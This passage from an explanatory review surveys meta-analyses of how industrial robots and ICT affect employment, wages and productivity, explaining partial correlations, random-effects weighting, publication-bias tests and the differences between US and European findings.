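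Even a complete count of jobs gained and lost in one industry can show a loss when total employment rose, because it leaves out the jobs that robots create in other industries. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their total omits these jobs. The net effect also depends on whether people who lose their jobs at competitors find other work. Finding this out requires data that follow workers after they leave a firm.

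In *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (2023), Aghion and colleagues count all jobs in French commuting zones, including those at local suppliers, shops and restaurants. Zones that invested more in manufacturing equipment gained jobs and had higher wages. This is again a relative effect, so it would include any jobs that moved from zones that invested less.

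## What reviews and meta-analyses find when the studies are pooled

Researchers with similar data on French manufacturers disagree about whether automation creates jobs, and estimates for local areas range from clear losses to implausibly large gains. A meta-analysis averages such estimates statistically and examines why they differ. Two meta-analyses of robots and employment both find an average close to zero, though one finds clearly worse results for the United States. Both measure how closely employment moves with robot use, not how many jobs each robot adds or removes. The evidence for ICT is weaker because the broadest review only counts how many studies found gains or losses.

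### Putting estimates on one scale

One study may estimate the change in a town's employment ratio for each extra robot per thousand workers, and another the growth of a firm's workforce after it buys its first robot. To average such results, researchers convert each one into a partial correlation coefficient. This is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely robots and employment move together after allowing for the study's controls:

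r = t/√(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df (the degrees of freedom) is roughly the number of observations. The standard error of r is r/t.

Suppose one study compares about 700 areas and finds a job loss, with a t of −3. Its r is −0.11, with a standard error of 0.038. Another study compares about 10,000 firms and finds a gain, with a t of 2. Its r is 0.02, with a standard error of 0.01. Their average depends on how much weight each one gets:

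| Method | Weight on the study of areas | Weight on the study of firms | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 50% | 50% | −0.046 |
| Fixed effect | 7% | 93% | +0.011 |
| Random effects | 47% | 53% | −0.042 |

The fixed-effect method weights each study by 1/(standard error)². This makes sense if the true effect is the same everywhere and results differ only by chance. The random-effects method allows the true effect to vary, so it adds the variance of the true effects to each squared standard error, which makes the weights more equal. The table assumes that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1. Random effects is more realistic here, because robots may have different effects in Michigan and Bavaria.

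The conversion loses the number of jobs. In a simple regression,

r = effect per robot × (standard deviation of robot exposure ÷ standard deviation of employment changes)

Suppose two studies both find that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment ratio by 0.4 points, and that exposure has a standard deviation of one robot per thousand workers in both. If employment changes have a standard deviation of 2 points in the first study, its r is −0.2. If they have a standard deviation of 8 points in the second, because a recession hit some areas much harder than others, its r is only −0.05. An r near zero means that robots explain little of the variation in employment, but the loss per robot can still be noticeable.

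### Detecting publication bias

Journals may prefer statistically significant results, and researchers may stop looking once they find the result they expected. Suppose robots have no effect on jobs, but journals publish only statistically significant losses, those with a t of about −2 or lower. A study with 100 observations would need an r of about −0.2 to be published, while one with 10,000 would need about −0.02. Among published studies, the smaller ones would therefore report larger job losses.

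Researchers look for this pattern by plotting each r against its precision. Without bias, the points should form a symmetrical funnel, with imprecise estimates scattered widely on both sides of the precise ones. They also fit a line:

r = b₀ + b₁ × standard error of r

The slope b₁ measures the bias, and b₀ is the expected result of a perfectly precise study. In the example, b₁ is about −2 and b₀ is zero, so the test correctly shows bias and no real effect.

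Real differences between studies can also look like publication bias in the test. Local studies often compare a few hundred areas, while firm studies may compare tens of thousands of firms. If robots reduce employment in exposed areas but raise it at the firms that buy them, the smaller studies will report worse effects on employment even if journals publish every study.

### The average effect of robots

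Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025), in *Robots vs. Workers*, pooled 644 employment estimates from 33 studies and found a minimal overall relationship between robots and employment. Their 2024 working paper, *Will robot replace workers?*, gives the details and has the same number of studies and estimates. They left out studies of how robots in one country affect jobs in another, such as Faber's study of Mexico.

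The working paper corrects the average for publication bias in several ways:

| Method | Average r for employment |
|---|---|
| No correction | −0.020 |
| Fitted line, six versions | −0.006 to +0.024 (none significant) |
| Most precise 10% of estimates only | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Only estimates with enough statistical power | +0.003 |
| Only estimates above a precision threshold set by the data | +0.007 |

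The uncorrected average is negative and statistically significant, but very small. By a common rule of thumb in economics, an r of 0.07 is small, 0.17 is medium and 0.33 is large. After correction, the average is even closer to zero and could be positive or negative.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates have an average r of −0.22, and their main local result is a loss of about six jobs per robot. By a rough conversion, an r of −0.02 in their data would correspond to a loss of slightly more than half a job per robot. This illustrates the scale but is not a pooled estimate of jobs, because the conversion would differ in other data.

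The abstract of the 2024 working paper reports a publication bias towards negative outcomes, "especially concerning wages", which implies some bias for employment too. The abstract of the 2025 published article mentions bias only for wages. None of the six fitted lines for employment has a significant slope, so the case for bias in employment rests on the shift from −0.020 to slightly above zero when Guarascio and colleagues keep only precise estimates. That shift could also occur because the studies with precise estimates differ from the rest in other ways. The largest samples include almost 800,000 firms in one study and nearly 900,000 individuals in the German one, and those countries may not resemble the United States.

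The narrower conclusion fits the employment tests better, but these tests are weak. In the simplest test, the slope is −0.5, with a 95% range from about −2.1 to +1.0. This range includes both no bias and bias as severe as in the example above.

The published article reports worse outcomes in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. The American result is the best supported for employment. In the working paper, an estimate from the United States has an r about 0.17 lower than one from a developed country outside the United States and the EU, if the two are otherwise alike. Adding up the coefficients gives these predictions for studies that use an instrument and are otherwise at the baseline:

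| Place | Predicted r for employment |
|---|---|
| United States | −0.10 |
| European Union | −0.01 |
| Other developed countries | +0.07 |

The size of the predicted effect for the United States is above the 0.07 threshold for a small effect. It shrinks to about −0.06 when more precise estimates get more weight, but the gap between the United States and other developed countries remains significant. Guarascio and colleagues suggest that labour market rules and other national institutions may explain such differences. Their regression cannot test this because it includes the country but no measures of its institutions.

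The evidence on manufacturing and middle-skilled jobs is less clear. In the working paper, wage results were worse for both, but neither affected the employment estimates enough to stay in the final regression. The published finding therefore does not prove that robots reduced the number of middle-skilled jobs.

### The University of Canterbury meta-analysis

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Robotics upon Labour Employment* (Tier, 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, found a similar average across a much larger set of estimates, 2,438 from 32 studies. The average r is −0.027 and the median is −0.012, but individual estimates range from −0.93 to +0.74.

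The fixed-effect method fails badly on these data because one study of Colombia has so many observations that it receives more than 99% of the weight, which makes the average almost entirely Colombia's result. With random effects, the average is −0.027 and statistically significant. When Tier also gives each estimate less weight if it comes from a study with many estimates, the average shrinks to −0.009 and is no longer significant. Correcting for publication bias changes these two averages to −0.023 and +0.005, neither of them significant, though the tests show no clear sign of bias.

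The number of estimates per study matters because it varies so much. Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper contains 349 estimates, Faber's 265 and a study of Brazil 407. These three papers account for about 40% of the total, although two of them largely concern robots abroad. Two other American studies together supply only five estimates. Tier also counts two versions of the German study as separate studies.

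The two meta-analyses share several studies, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, the German study and the European study by Klenert and colleagues, so they do not confirm each other independently. Their agreement does show that the average does not depend much on how researchers select and weight the estimates.

Tier also compares the average r in five American studies. It is −0.22 for Acemoglu and Restrepo and between −0.03 and −0.01 for the other four. Tier concludes that the American result is sensitive to the method and the context. The context does matter, since three of the other four studies start in 2004 or 2005, and other research finds that the losses faded after about 2010. But part of the gap may come from converting the results into correlations. Sequeira and colleagues use Acemoglu and Restrepo's data but add the square of robot exposure. Neither coefficient alone then gives the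 whole effect of robots, so converting them one at a time can make the effect look smaller than it is.

### Which features of a study predict its result

Both meta-analyses use a further regression to test which features of a study go with higher or lower estimates. The table shows how much each feature changes r:

| Feature of the estimate | Guarascio and colleagues | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Compares regions | No clear difference | −0.05 |
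| Compares industries | No clear difference | +0.06 |
| Follows individuals | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Uses an ordinary regression, not an instrument | +0.08 | No clear difference |
| Measures long-run effects | −0.07 | Not tested |
| Covers only non-routine jobs | +0.12 | Not tested |
| Uses robot data from outside the IFR | No clear difference | +0.02 |
| Covers only manufacturing jobs | No clear difference | +0.02 |

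Regional and industry estimates differ by 0.10. Tier describes the differences between regions, industries and individuals as too small to matter because each is below 0.07, but this gap exceeds that threshold. A plausible explanation is that a comparison of regions can include the shops and builders that lose business when a factory cuts jobs, while a comparison of industries usually leaves them out.

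Tier cites an earlier meta-analysis by Terzidis and co-authors of 1,158 estimates from 77 studies on automation in general. It found gains at the level of firms and industries but displacement at the level of occupations. This too is what one would expect if machines take over certain jobs while the firms that buy them grow. None of these results gives the total effect for a country.

Ordinary regressions probably give higher estimates than regressions that use an instrument because growing firms buy robots and hire staff at the same time. Guarascio and colleagues find this pattern even when they compare estimates from the same study, though the difference shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03. Tier finds no difference between the two methods, so the bias may be smaller than critics of ordinary regressions suppose, or other differences between the studies may hide it.

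In most versions of the regression, the estimated employment effects are worse in the long run than in the short run, which contradicts the usual expectation that jobs disappear first and return later. Guarascio and colleagues treat this result with caution because it is not significant in every version. They also find that frequently cited studies report slightly worse employment effects, so reading only the most famous papers gives a gloomier picture than the full set of estimates supports.

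The largest differences in Tier are between estimates with different control variables. Estimates that control for the ethnic make-up of the population have an r 0.11 lower than those that don't. The r is 0.08 lower with a control for population size and 0.10 higher with a control for age. Tier recommends that researchers include all three controls. However, its regression does not include the country studied, and American studies are especially likely to control for race. The lower r in estimates that control for ethnicity may therefore reflect research on the United States, where other evidence points to larger losses.

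In the working paper by Guarascio and colleagues, all the study features together explain only about 27% of the variation in the employment estimates. The rest comes from chance or from differences nobody has yet coded.

### Counting findings for ICT and robots

Hötte and colleagues reviewed 127 studies published in academic journals between 1988 and April 2021, all covering at least one developed country. They judged the studies too different for a comparison of effect sizes, so they sorted them by their findings instead. Of the 127 studies, 89 report a net employment effect:

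| Technology | Positive | Depends | Weak | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT | 7 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 26 |
| Robots | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Innovation | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Productivity measures | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Other measures | 8 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 29 |
| All studies | 26 | 31 | 16 | 16 | 89 |

"Depends" means the result varies, for example between skilled and unskilled workers. "Weak" means it is negligible or barely significant. Some studies cover several technologies, so the rows add up to more than 89.

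Positive findings outnumber negative ones for both ICT and robots, but with so few studies the differences could easily be due to chance. Seven of the nine clear findings for ICT are positive, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a result at least that positive would still occur about 9% of the time. The lead of five to three for robots is very weak evidence of a gain. About two-thirds of the ICT studies found neither a clear gain nor a clear loss, which is more informative than the lead of positive over negative findings.

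The innovation studies suggest one reason why findings for ICT vary. They mostly link new products to more jobs, but they find mixed effects for new production methods. *The effects of product and process innovation on employment* (Arenas Díaz, Guerrero and Heijs, 2024) describes the same pattern in research on firms. ICT includes both kinds of innovation, so the effect a study finds should depend on which kind it measures.

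Counting the studies that find a significant effect is less informative than pooling their estimates, because a count ignores the size and precision of each estimate. Suppose robots lower the employment ratio by 0.2 points, and ten studies each estimate this with a standard error of 0.15. On average, only about three will find a significant loss, so a count would look like evidence of little effect. Averaging the ten estimates would give a loss of about 0.2 points, with a 95% range from 0.11 to 0.29. More research would not improve the count, because about 70 out of a hundred such studies would still find no significant loss.

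Hötte and colleagues argue that publication bias should not distort the balance much. Among the studies that test for each effect, 67% find displacement, 81% find new tasks and 70% find higher real incomes. These shares are similar, so any bias should affect all three about equally. This is only partly reassuring, because the three tests do not require equally strong evidence. A study can count as support for higher real incomes if it finds that productivity rose, even if it has no evidence that the gain led to more spending or more jobs.

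They also point out that none of the nine robot studies that found new tasks for workers reported a clear net loss of jobs. But a study that finds new jobs is more likely to find that total employment did not fall, so this is weak evidence of how often robots create enough jobs to replace the ones they remove.

### Wages and productivity

If robots reduced the demand for labour without reducing employment, wages should have fallen, but pooled estimates show no clear sign that they did. *Robots and Wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) pools 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and finds an average wage effect close to zero. *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024) finds the same using 2,586 estimates from 52 studies.

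Jurkat and colleagues find little publication bias overall, but they find a bias towards negative wage results in papers on the United States. Guarascio and colleagues find bias in wage estimates generally, though they use only 195 estimates from papers that also studied employment. If research on American jobs has the same bias towards negative results, selective reporting may explain part of the gap between the United States and other countries. Neither study tests this for employment.

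Studies of robots and productivity give a clue to the size of the productivity effect. *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2024) pooled more than 1,800 estimates from 81 studies and found a strong bias towards publishing positive results. After correction for this bias, robots raised productivity only marginally, if at all. The results also suggest that firms with few robots face adjustment costs, so gains may appear only once they use more.

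This weakens the argument that large productivity gains have offset large job losses. If the gains are marginal, cheaper goods and higher incomes can have created only a few jobs. But marginal gains also cast doubt on the idea that displacement was large. A plant that makes the same output with 70 workers instead of 100 has raised its output per worker by 43%. If robots often replaced workers on this scale, studies of labour productivity should find big gains, unless the plants also hired many people for new tasks. The pooled results fit better with modest effects in both directions than with two large effects that cancel out.

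A small net loss of jobs is still possible, because robots that save little money can displace workers without creating many jobs elsewhere, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. A loss that small would not show up in these averages.

### Opposite effects and shared methods

An average near zero can come from studies that all find little effect or from gains and losses that cancel out. There is a good deal of cancelling out in the employment estimates. Results are worse for the United States than for other developed countries, worse in studies of regions than in studies of industries, and worse for routine workers than for non-routine ones. An average across these groups is a poor forecast for any of them. The average also depends on what researchers have chosen to study. If more had studied Detroit and fewer had studied Spanish manufacturers, it would be lower even though robots had the same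 effects.

Nor is the average a net employment effect, because averaging firm studies and local studies does not add the jobs that each leaves out.

The studies are also open to many of the same errors. Of Tier's 32 studies, 25 use IFR data and 24 draw at least partly on Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Pooling reduces errors that differ from study to study, because they tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce errors that affect most of the studies in the same way, such as assigning robots to the wrong industries or mistaking trouble in the car industry for an effect of robots. The published margins of error don't account for these shared errors, so the average looks more certain than it is.

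The choice of robot data seems to matter little for the average employment result. Tier finds that estimates from sources other than the IFR are only 0.02 higher, and Guarascio and colleagues find no clear difference. For wages, however, Guarascio and colleagues find that estimates based on IFR data are 0.13 lower than the rest. These comparisons are limited because few studies use other data, and those that do often cover different countries or study individual firms.
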